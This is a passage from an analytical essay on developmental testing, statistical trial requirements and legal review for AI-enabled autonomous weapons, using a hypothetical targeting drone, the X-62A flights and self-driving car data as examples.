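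This is roughly the reasoning in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It drops comprehensive testing as a goal for many AI components, for much the same reasons as the IDA researchers, and calls for "pervasive" testing throughout development, starting with research and prototypes. It makes an exception for AI with human-written rules, which for a tester is "just software", with the usual problems of software.

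The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers complete systems that act physically in the world, whether they use machine learning or complicated written rules. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so neither it nor Directive 3000.09 covers software that only recommends targets. The AI guidebook is still relevant to such software.

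For the desert drone, the work starts with the requirement. The autonomy guidebook criticises requirements that are "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". If the Army asks for a drone that "accurately identifies armoured vehicles", a tester can object, before anyone signs a contract, that it is unclear whether a drone that finds every tank but also attacks every bus would qualify. The tester might propose separate limits for missed tanks and for attacks on buses, lorries and wrecks, each within stated ranges of distance, dust and light. The AI guidebook adds that being testable in principle is not enough. A limit of one wrong attack in a billion is clear, but no army could afford the trials needed to check it.

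Testers then examine the training data. Suppose the contractor has 10,000 pictures of tanks, of which 9,500 show open ground, and 10,000 pictures of buses, of which 9,800 show a paved road. A model could ignore the vehicles altogether, call everything on a road a bus and everything else a tank, and be right this often:

(9,500 + 9,800) / 20,000 = 96.5%

It would do just as well on held-back pictures with the same mixture. It would also misclassify all 500 tanks on roads and all 200 buses off them. A tester who counts the pictures by vehicle and background can spot this danger in an afternoon, before the contractor has trained anything, and ask for more pictures of tanks on roads and buses on sand. Testers should also check how the contractor split the pictures. If neighbouring frames from one video are in both the training and test sets, the model will be tested on pictures almost identical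 to those it was trained on, and its score will be too high.

All this requires access to the data, which depends on the contract. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose how they designed their systems and which parts use AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the October review, an Air Force official told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Extra effort cannot easily make up for a late start here, because a tester who arrives after the contract is signed may have to buy access that the government could have demanded at the start, from a supplier with little reason to sell it cheaply.

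The next step is to test components before the whole. Say the drone has to detect an object, classify it, track it while flying towards it, and confirm that it is inside the permitted area. If these steps succeed 98%, 95%, 97% and 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds in

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 89%

of cases. A trial of the finished drone would give the 89% without revealing which part to improve. Component tests identify the classifier as the weakest.

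Component test reports can also mislead. The contractor probably tested the classifier on neat pictures with the vehicle in the middle. In flight, it receives whatever the detector passes on, perhaps half a vehicle at the edge of the frame. If its success rate falls to 80% on these pictures, the whole chain succeeds only about 75% of the time, even though every component has a good test report. Engineers therefore also have to put the parts together early, perhaps in a cheap substitute aircraft, which the autonomy guidebook calls a surrogate platform.

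In these trials the drone should record its internal decisions, which the guidebook calls cognitive instrumentation. A useful record would hold the camera image, each object the drone considered and the score it gave it, the objects it rejected, and the moment it committed to an attack. If the drone hit the right tank in all of ten trials, the records might show that in three of them it had been flying towards a burnt-out lorry until the tank drove into view. Without the records, the Army would count ten successes. Engineers need to plan for the recorder early, because a finished drone may not have enough spare computing power and storage, and adding the recorder later can change the timing of the software that testers are trying to observe.

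Testers still cannot tell from a record of scores why the model gave the lorry a high one. But the record lets them find near misses, which are far more common than wrong attacks and so provide much more data.

CNAS wants the services to put operators alongside developers early in a programme. An engineer may draw a green box around anything the drone has detected, and a soldier may take green to mean that the drone has confirmed an enemy. Changing the colour takes an hour in the second month of development, but by the final trials it may also mean revising manuals and training courses that show green boxes.

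### Approval one task at a time

The autonomy guidebook also lists task-based certification among its methods. Armies already certify people this way. A soldier qualifies to drive a lorry, then to drive it at night, and separately to handle explosives, and no single certificate covers all of a soldier's duties. Officials could make a series of findings for the desert drone, as in this invented example.

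| Task | Evidence so far | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to an area and return | Flights in wind, dust and jamming | Approved |
| Stay inside the area | Flights with a verified monitor and false position signals | Approved |
| Find vehicles and report them to an operator | Trials by day; few at dusk | Approved by day |
| Attack a tank that an operator has selected | Trials by day over open desert | Approved there, by day |
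| Search for tanks and attack them unaided | Good results on tanks; few trials with buses or wrecks | Not approved |

Certifying the drone one task at a time has practical advantages for people who want weapons sooner. The Army could have a scouting drone in the spring while testers kept working on the last task, and the scouting flights would collect the pictures of buses and wrecks that the trials lacked. If the last task never won approval, the Army would still have a useful drone. Under a single certificate for the whole drone, officials would feel pressure to approve the last task in order to release the first four.

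Tasks interact, however, so testers must try combinations and decide which ones matter. A driver who is good on ice and good in the dark may still be dangerous on ice in the dark. A drone's test results are also harder to generalize than a person's. An examiner can watch a learner drive along twenty streets and license her for a whole country, because long experience has taught examiners how skill on those streets carries over to others. Nobody has comparable experience with a new classifier, so a finding that it attacks selected tanks well in one desert is much weaker evidence of how it will perform in another than a driving test is of how someone will drive elsewhere.

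Soldiers also need to know which tasks the findings cover, and the drone's software should block the others. If a drone can search for tanks unaided but isn't approved to, changing one software setting would let it do so, and a unit under attack will be tempted to make that change.

### Twenty-one flights in the X-62A

The best public example of this way of working is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers modified it so that its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, used it to test whether machine-learning software could fly safely in mock dogfights.

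Developers had trained these pilots in simulation, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many manoeuvres and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. In a simulated contest in 2020, one of them beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. In December 2022 the team loaded learned pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A. The first flights used simulated opponents and weapons, so they risked little more than the aircraft itself. The X-62A behaved somewhat differently from the simulation, as the programme manager said he had expected.

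The team made 21 test flights between then and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or roughly 5,000 per flight. Air forces normally make such changes slowly, because an error in flight-critical software can destroy the aircraft. By September the X-62A was flying against a real F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, progressed to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour.

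Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the learned pilot off. They never needed to during the dogfights. But if 1,200 miles an hour was the speed at which the two aircraft were closing, which is 1,760 feet a second, a person had little time to help:

2,000 / 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

The programme therefore needed other protection. The learned pilots had to obey the rules that human pilots follow in mock combat, which set a minimum altitude and normally keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart. The X-62A's systems could also return control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded set limits, a form of runtime assurance. Because these protections did not depend on the learned pilots being right, the team could rewrite them repeatedly without proving each version safe from first principles.

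This case is encouraging for anyone who thinks the bottleneck is practice. Testers, pilots and developers worked together from the start, increased the risk in steps, and moved from simulated opponents to a real one in less than a year. They did this before the Pentagon had written much of its guidance. The AI guidebook, published more than a year after the dogfights, leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a future edition.

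The results show less than the publicity implied. The Air Force did not release the score of the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how well the AI pilots fought. The software also kept changing over the 21 flights, so they don't count as 21 trials of one system. They are good evidence that the team could develop such software safely, but weak evidence of how often the last version would make a mistake.

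The flights provide hardly any evidence about choosing targets. There was only one opponent, and its identity was agreed beforehand. No airliner crossed the area, and nobody fired a real weapon. As far as public accounts show, the learned pilot received the other aircraft's position as data over a radio link, so it did not have to recognise an enemy in a camera image. A learned pilot could have stayed within every distance and altitude limit while chasing the wrong aircraft.

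Experienced people can miss this difference. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A for about an hour. According to the Associated Press, he said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons. He had good reason to trust it to fly, but an hour of hard turns gave him no evidence about whether it could tell a bomber from an airliner, so the flight did not justify trusting it with launch decisions.

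In Swedish flights in 2025, Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence company, divided the work more cautiously. They let machine-learning software fly a Gripen E in long-range mock combat, with a safety pilot aboard. On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, but firing was left to the pilot. Under task-by-task approval, these flights supply evidence for manoeuvring and giving advice, while firing remains a person's task.

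### Testers who help to build

A tester who has spent two years helping to improve a drone may find it hard to fail it, because she knows the engineers and a bad result in the final trials would reflect on her own work. Congress created the Director's office in 1983 because many members doubted that the services were judging their own weapons strictly enough. Two years later the Pentagon cancelled Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, after spending about $1.8 billion on it. Realistic tests had shown that the gun did too little to justify its cost. Testers who had helped to design it might have found those results harder to report.

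With machine learning, testers can also lose their independence without becoming friendly with the contractor, even if everyone behaves honestly. Suppose early testers use the same 5,000 pictures to check each version of the classifier, and tell the contractor each time which ones it got wrong. The contractor adjusts the model until it gets them right. After twenty rounds the score is excellent, but the contractor has in effect trained the model on those pictures, so the score no longer indicates how it will do on new ones.

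Both problems have fairly cheap remedies. One team can help the developers while another, with a different boss, runs the final trials. The second team can keep a set of pictures and places that no developer has seen, and use it once. If the drone fails and the contractor fixes it, the team needs a fresh set. But this takes two groups of people who understand machine learning. It also makes the cut to the Director's office harder to defend, because the more closely the services' testers work with developers, the more the Pentagon needs someone outside the services to check the result.

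A harder objection is that more and earlier tests do not help if nobody can say what result counts as a pass. Suppose the early testers do everything right and report that the drone attacks one civilian vehicle in 500 in clear air and one in 50 in dust. The officials at the fielding review now know much more than they would have without those tests, but Directive 3000.09 gives them no figure to compare these rates with. They could restrict the drone to clear air, send it back, or approve it for everything because the enemy is at the border.

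CNAS recognises part of this problem. It recommends that the offices responsible for the Pentagon's AI principles work with engineers to turn words such as "equitability" into measures that testers can assess, and share case studies so that testers develop common practices. This would settle what to measure, but somebody would still have to set the passing threshold. That requires judging how much risk to civilians and soldiers a mission is worth, and testers have no special authority to make that judgement.

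One option is to hold the drone to a human performance standard, a method included in the autonomy guidebook. Testers could show the same scenes to trained gunners and require the drone to make no more wrong attacks than they do. This is a sensible minimum, and early trials with soldiers would supply the figures. But the number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. If gunners make one wrong attack in 200 and carry out ten attacks a day, they make a wrong attack about once every twenty days. A fleet of drones with the same error rate that carries out 400 attacks a day will make about two wrong attacks a day.

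## How many trials would be enough

A passing score is useful only if testers can run enough trials to check whether a weapon meets it. People who blame the technology think adequate evidence about a trained weapon is unobtainable, while people who blame testing think nobody has paid for it yet. Calculating how many trials are needed can settle much of this disagreement, because the number depends mainly on how rare the mistake has to be.

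### A run without failures

Suppose the Army wants to know whether the desert drone attacks fewer than 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets. Testers send it past *n* such vehicles, and it attacks none. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run like this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers want that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A drone with an error rate of *p* or worse would then pass at most one time in twenty, so testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. Taking logarithms gives

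*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| One in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

Testers have to choose a column before they start. If they plan for 299 trials, see a failure, and then carry on to 473, they have given a bad drone two chances to pass.

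The 95% confidence level is also a choice. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components. At 50% confidence, 69 trials without a failure would be enough to support a 1% limit on the failure rate, while 99% confidence would require 459.

The rule can also reject good weapons. A drone that errs once in 1,000 encounters has a tenth of the error rate that a 1% limit allows, but it would still have about a one-in-four chance of making a mistake in 299 trials and failing the test. A contractor who wants to be fairly sure of passing must either build something much better than the limit requires or pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

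Trials without failures are evidence only about conditions like those tested. An engineer on a mailing list calculated from the RAND report that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each might be enough to check crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

### Twenty-nine mines, or three thousand

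*Amended Protocol II* (1996) sets two limits for a simple weapon, the scattered anti-personnel mine. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Under the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer needs to test 29 mines to check the first limit and 2,995 to check the second. It can arm them all on the same day and wait four months for the results.

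Testing a mine's two mechanisms separately also takes far fewer mines, a reduction that isn't available for a classifier. If 29 mines all destroy themselves on time, and the back-up deactivates another 299 in which engineers have disabled the self-destruct mechanism, the failure rates are probably below 10% and 1%, which multiply to the required one in 1,000. That takes 328 mines instead of 2,995. However, confidence in the combined result is at least 90% instead of 95%, and the rates can be multiplied only if the two failures are independent.

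The treaty requires that mines be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, but it does not specify a number of trials, a level of confidence or the test conditions. If a state tested ten mines and all ten destroyed themselves, it could rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, yet it might think it had complied.

The same two limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Scattered anti-vehicle mines, which are closer to the desert drone, need a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate for them. A state could postpone the limits for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect for that state. Belarus made a declaration under the provision allowing this in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

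### The cost of 120 battlefields

A classifier, unlike a mine's timer, needs separate trials for each set of conditions. As an illustration, take five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of jamming, and decoys either present or absent. That makes 120 combinations, and showing an error rate below 1% in each of them takes

120 × 299 = 35,880 trials

At 20 flights a day, the roughly 35,900 trial flights would take almost five years. If each flight cost $10,000, an invented figure, the total would be about $359 million. That is less than 1% of the $55 billion the administration requested for the Pentagon's autonomy group, so an army that wanted this evidence could afford it.

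But one civilian vehicle attacked in every 100 is a terrible error rate. For a rate of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 3.6 million flights at a cost of $36 billion, and no army will spend that on testing one version of one weapon.

Even the cheaper programme would give some misleading results. If the drone's true error rate were exactly 1% everywhere, it would still pass in about six of the 120 combinations by chance, and a reader would probably conclude that it was especially good in, say, snow.

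Statisticians can cut the number of flights by testing only some combinations of conditions. Twenty well-chosen combinations can include every pair of conditions in this example, such as jamming with fog or decoys with forest, and 299 trials of each come to 5,980. This works if conditions cause failures singly or in pairs, but it could miss a failure that needs fog, jamming and decoys together.

The Department of Defense requires its testers to use statistical methods of this general kind, and advises them to work in stages, using early results to decide where to test next. Its autonomy guidebook estimates that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet could easily run to "billions to trillions of combinations", so 120 is a drastic simplification.

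Many trials do not require flying the drone. Engineers can film civilian vehicles from a cheap aircraft and run the film through the classifier, which might take an afternoon for 30,000 vehicles. Each vehicle counts as roughly one trial, however many frames it appears in. The results are good evidence of how the classifier performs in the conditions filmed, but they do not show how the whole drone behaves when jamming sends it to the wrong valley.

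### When half the tanks are not tanks

Error rates that sound excellent can still produce a bad weapon if targets are rare. Suppose a classifier recognises 99% of valid targets (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99% of everything else (its specificity). These are illustrative figures. The drone flies over 10,000 objects, of which one in 100 is a valid target:

valid targets identified = 100 × 99% = 99

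other objects wrongly identified = 9,900 × 1% = 99

Half of the things it identifies as targets are not targets. If it attacks everything it identifies, half of its attacks are wrong.

The same classifier would look much better on a test set in which half the pictures show tanks, because only 1% of its identifications there would be wrong. Both results are correct for their own mix of vehicles, but the commander needs the error rate for the area where she is about to send the drone. The 1% figure may be about right near the front, where perhaps half the vehicles are enemy armour, but it could be far too low behind the lines.

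For only 1% of its target identifications to be wrong when one object in 100 is a target, the classifier could mistake no more than about one non-target in 9,900 for a target. Checking that takes nearly 30,000 error-free trials on non-targets, a hundred times as many as checking for a 1% misidentification rate on non-targets. Adding more targets, such as tanks, to the test would not help.

### Simulated trials and borrowed evidence

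A computer can run trials far faster than a test range can. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Zacharias (2021), then chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, called for "massive use" of simulation. The Department of Defense thinks simulators could test an autonomous system in trillions of scenarios, but it advises against treating them as a replacement for live tests.

Simulation is useful for finding faults because engineers can confirm each one in a live trial. Researchers also use it to estimate how often faults occur, which is harder. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that put Autoware Universe, a self-driving program, through about 6,000 test episodes. The estimated crash rate was 4.16 per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times that of an average human driver. In this test, however, the simulator gave the program the true positions of surrounding objects, so the estimate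 covers the program's planning but not its ability to recognise a bus. Recognition is most of the problem for the desert drone.

To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the results of live trials, then run those trials and compare. If it predicts that the drone will miss 8% of tanks in dust, the drone should miss about 16 in 200 live trials. A result of 18 misses would be reassuring, but 35 would mean something was wrong with the simulated dust.

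Suppose the simulator also predicts one wrong attack per 10,000 buses. If that rate is right, 200 live passes would produce no wrong attack 98% of the time. If the real rate is ten times worse, they would still produce none 82% of the time. The live trials can hardly distinguish the two rates, so they validate the simulator for common events but not for rare, important ones like this.

Testers can partly avoid this by comparing scores instead of attacks. They could film a real bus, build the same scene in the simulator, and see whether the classifier gives both versions similar scores. Every pair provides information even if the drone never attacks a bus. The Department of Defense advises checking that both the average and the variability of the scores match, which matters here because wrong attacks come from unusually high scores.

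Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine simulated and live results. Start by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, and count each of *m* failure-free simulated trials as a fraction *w* of a live one. After *n* clean live trials, there is at least a 95% probability that the rate is below *p* if

(1 − *p*)^(*n* + 1 + *wm*) ≤ 0.05

For a 1% limit, the exponent must again reach 299. If 1,000 simulated trials are each worth a fifth of a live trial, the exponent is already 201, and testers need 98 live trials. If the simulated trials are worth nothing, testers need 298 live trials. If they are worth 0.3 of a live trial each, testers need none, which should cause concern. The method is sound, but it moves the argument from the number of trials to the value of *w*, which a programme office in a hurry will tend to overestimate.

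In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA paper, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) describe some weapons as "too dangerous to test live, but too difficult to simulate credibly". They propose treating these weapons like medical residents. The army first fields the least risky function under supervision, and the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. A scouting drone, for instance, could log every vehicle it would have attacked. If the fleet encountered 2,000 civilian vehicles a month, it would collect 30,000 trials in 15 months, under real conditions. Somebody would still have to establish what each vehicle was, and the footage may not show what is under a lorry's tarpaulin.

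### What driverless cars have shown

Self-driving cars are the best comparison, because engineers had to make the same calculation and then collected the data. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

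This was their most optimistic case. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. More common events require far fewer miles. For reported injuries, the zero-failure figure is 3.9 million miles, and showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

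Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million required if there are no deaths. However, the Tucson news report *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but if the death counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Either way, Waymo had not yet driven as many miles as RAND estimated were needed for deaths.

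The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which means about three for Waymo against about 58 for human drivers. That difference is much too large to be due to chance, though it comes from Waymo's own analysis.

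An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, had similar results. Over about 50 million miles, driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less common.

The answer took fewer than 161 million miles because the difference was larger than 20%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Large improvements take fewer trials to detect, which should encourage anyone who expects autonomous weapons to be far more careful than soldiers.

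The averages also combine very different results from different cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. In May 2026, after more than 200 million miles, Waymo paused its freeway service because of problems around construction sites.

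Most of this evidence came after Waymo had put the cars into service, which makes it an awkward model for weapons. American companies must report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, which other operators need not do, so the institute could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its rivals. An army would need the equivalent of mileage, the number of vehicles its drones observed but did not attack, and no public source gives that figure for any fielded weapon. Weapons also face adversaries who try to make them fail, whereas nobody in Phoenix is working to make Waymo's cars crash.

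### Better than what?

Waymo's results also depend on a comparison with human drivers, and someone has to choose what to compare a weapon with. Combat records cannot supply an error rate for the obvious candidate, a human soldier, because nobody counts the vehicles a gunner looked at and decided not to shoot. The Department of Defense concedes that relevant human standards may not exist for some tasks, and its tools for making such comparisons are still in development.

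Trials with gunners would fill the gap if they were big enough. Suppose gunners wrongly attack one vehicle in 200, and the Army hopes to show that the drone does so half as often. If the gunners' rate were known exactly, the formula that Kalra and Paddock use for cars would give about 2,500 drone trials. Testers would have to estimate that rate too, so they would need about 7,400 decisions by gunners and 7,400 by the drone. A few dozen soldiers could make the gunners' decisions in a few weeks by judging filmed scenes. They would be calmer and less tired than soldiers in combat, so the trials would probably understate how often gunners make mistakes in war and hold the drone to a stricter standard than gunners meet there.

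It is less clear which human to use as the benchmark. The average driver includes drunk ones, and alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal American crashes. Insurance researchers faced a similar problem and compared Waymo both with all drivers and with drivers of new cars that have modern safety aids. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of all drivers and 90% lower than those of the new-car group, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The stricter comparison made little difference there, but it might for a weapon. The desert drone should be compared with the same drone with an operator who approves each target, not with a gunner using an old sight. Porter and colleagues expect the public, the law and soldiers to demand more of autonomous systems in any case.

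Another possibility is to require that the drone do less harm than the weapon it replaces. This is Luckey's argument about landmines, and its advantage is that it measures what would actually change. Armies have factory and range data on duds and accuracy, but they would also need records of how many civilians the old weapon harmed per mission, and where such records exist they are mostly secret or incomplete. The comparison is also easy to rig through the choice of old weapon. An anti-vehicle mine cannot recognise a bus, so it is easier to improve on than a missile whose operator picks each target, and the programme office will be tempted to say that the drone replaces the mine. And, as with Luckey's improved mine, commanders who trust the new weapon may use it in more places, so total harm could rise even if harm per mission fell.

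An absolute limit requires no data about soldiers or older weapons, but somebody with the authority must set it, because humanitarian law doesn't specify an error rate. It works better as a limit on wrong attacks per mission than per vehicle. Suppose a ministry accepts one wrong attack in 1,000 missions. If the drone meets 20 civilian vehicles on each mission, as it might in the desert, its error rate per vehicle must be below one in 20,000, and the zero-failure rule requires about 60,000 clean trials. That is a lot of filming, but an army could do it before fielding the drone.

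Over a motorway with 20,000 vehicles, the same limit requires an error rate below one in 20 million, and about 60 million trials without an error to demonstrate it. Ten cameras above roads that each carry 100,000 vehicles a day would film 60 million vehicles in two months. But many of those would be the same commuters in the same light, and none would resemble the traffic leaving a besieged city, where cars with mattresses on their roofs drive past burning wrecks.

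## Whether an approval survives a change in the software

Test results from film of 60,000 vehicles are evidence about the version of the classifier that was tested. If the contractor sends new software a month after officials approve the desert drone, how much of that evidence still applies depends on what the contractor changed. An approval can also become outdated without any change to the software if the enemy changes something.

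### Four kinds of change

A code patch is the easiest change to deal with. If the contractor fixes a fault in the battery software, for example, the classifier's parameters don't change, so it should give every image the same score as before. Engineers can check this by running the stored film through both versions. If all the scores match, the evidence about recognition still holds, and testers need to repeat only the trials that involve the battery.

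Some patches look just as harmless but fail this check. Changing how the camera software shrinks pictures changes the pixels the classifier receives. Moving the model to a cheaper chip often means rounding its parameters. The Department of Defense's manual on AI and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), tells operational testers to consider how compressing or converting a model affects it. If AI wrote the patch, Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to approve any changes to safety-critical functions, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

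Retraining is more serious because engineers adjust the model on new pictures, which may change any of its parameters, so the old test result no longer describes the drone. Testers can reuse the stored film, its labels and the test plan, but they must run the film through the retrained model and repeat live flights.

The old result does put some limit on the new model's error rate. The new model can mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank only if the old model made the same mistake or the two models disagree, so

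new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the old model errs on fewer than one civilian vehicle in 20,000, and the two models disagree on about one in 1,000, the new model's error rate is at most 21 in 20,000, or about one in 950. That is a poor guarantee by itself, but film of 60,000 vehicles would contain only about 60 disagreements, and a person could look at all of them in a morning. The result would hold for traffic like that in the film.

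A drone that keeps learning in service leaves testers with no fixed version to examine. Fifty identical drones could be running fifty different models within a week, depending on what each had flown over, and the test results would describe only their common starting point. Nobody is aboard to label what the drone sees, so it would probably have to learn partly from its own guesses. If it misidentified one bus, it could then become more likely to misidentify the next. The test evidence would still hold for parts that do not learn, such as a separate monitor that keeps the drone inside its area. A drone that only records film for engineers to use later is not learning in service, and its next version is an ordinary retrained model.

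The enemy or the setting can also change while the model stays the same. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attackers' sensors stop recognising them as military objectives. The earlier test results then hold only for tanks without tyres. Soldiers would soon notice drones flying past tanks, but they would be slower to notice a change in civilian traffic, such as families leaving a town with luggage piled on their car roofs.

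### How a better model can get worse

Suppose the contractor retrains the classifier on pictures of tyre-covered tanks. Testers then run the old and new versions on 10,000 pictures, with these invented results.

| Pictures | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tanks | 4,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Tanks covered in tyres | 1,000 | 700 | 100 |
| Buses and lorries with bare roofs | 4,500 | 9 | 9 |
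| Buses and lorries with loaded roofs | 500 | 1 | 21 |
| All | 10,000 | 790 | 210 |

The new version raises accuracy from 92.1% to 97.9%, but it mistakes 30 of the 5,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, three times as many as the old one. All of the increase comes from vehicles with loads on their roofs. A report that gave only the accuracy figures would make the new version look better.

The likely reason is that the model has learned to treat dark, lumpy shapes on top of a vehicle as a sign of a tank. A tyre-covered tank that used to score 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, might now score 0.8. A bus with luggage on its roof has some of the same features, so its score might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The model uses the same parameters to score every image, so engineers cannot raise the score of one kind of vehicle and be sure that the scores of others will stay the same.

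Training also aims for a low average error, so getting 600 more tanks right and 20 more buses and lorries wrong counts as a large improvement. Engineers can give mistakes about buses more weight, or add pictures of loaded buses, but they have to know about the problem first. Because training involves chance, retraining can even make the model worse at recognising things unrelated to the new pictures. The test manual warns that the same data can produce different models on different runs.

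A regression test looks for this kind of damage. Testers keep the cases that the old version passed and check whether the new version still passes them. Assume that the new version repeats the old one's single error on loaded roofs, so that the two disagree on 20 of these vehicles and the old version is right every time. If they were equally good at loaded roofs, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all 20 favouring the old version would be

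(1/2)²⁰ ≈ one in a million

Even five disagreements would be suspicious if they all favored a given version, because chance alone would produce that result only one time in 32. Comparing case by case also finds swaps that the totals hide, since both versions miss 80 plain tanks but may not miss the same 80.

Testers need to compare each new version with the one that officials approved, as well as with the last one. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse on buses than the last, the tenth could be five points worse than the approved version even though every update passed its test.

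A regression test cannot find failures in cases that are missing from its collection. Without any loaded roofs in the collection, the new version would have looked like an improvement. Under the test manual, the testers' private dataset grows more comprehensive over time, which is meant to reduce this problem.

### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 requires states to review a "new" weapon, and lawyers have long accepted that a modified weapon can be new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews covers existing weapons whose function a state has altered, and weapons modified after they have passed a review. Changes that soldiers make to a weapon at the front can also require a review, according to the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War*.

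Lawyers have begun to apply this to software. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article from the English barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers, argues that an update that changes how a system selects or engages targets is "not cosmetic" and can make the system new. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) says that software for processing target data requires a legal review, and that a novel use of existing equipment may require one too. So the drone's retrained classifier would probably need a new review in Britain, while the battery patch would not.

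The tyre example shows the problem with asking whether an update alters the weapon's function. The contractor meant the drone to do the same job better, but its error rate for loaded buses rose from 0.2% to 4.2%. This matters legally because the lawyers approved the drone on the basis of its error rates. Nobody can know about the increase until testers have run the regression test, so lawyers need test results to decide whether to hold a review, as well as to conduct one. An importing state is in a worse position, since the seller may send an update without any test results.

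For weapons that learn in service, the proposal with the most support among legal scholars is to repeat the review in the field. But a state has to find out whether a weapon is lawful before using it, and between field reviews soldiers would be using a version that no lawyer had considered. A drone that learns what counts as a tank could become unlawful to use days before a review finds the problem. Field reviews are therefore acceptable only where the learning carries little legal risk, such as learning to save battery. The alternative is to approve the capacity to learn in advance, but then the state must satisfy itself that every version the drone could become is lawful.

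In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) considers, among other questions, when a review must take place. Buchan treats review as a "dyadic process" that can help inform commanders how to use complex technology lawfully. This suits software updates well, because lawyers could approve the new classifier for tanks in open desert and attach a warning about roads and loaded roofs, which is more useful to a commander than a yes or no alone.

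### What "substantially differ" leaves out

American policy explicitly calls for a legal review when an autonomous weapon is modified. It is less clear whether the modified weapon also needs new approval from senior officials. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires both senior reviews again if the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, and so fall outside the approval. The directive does not define "substantially".

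Retraining may not count as changing an algorithm. The test manual's glossary defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, a contractor who runs the same process on new pictures gets a new model without changing the algorithm. The definition comes from the manual, not the directive, so officials could reasonably ignore it, but a programme office that wanted to avoid the reviews could cite it.

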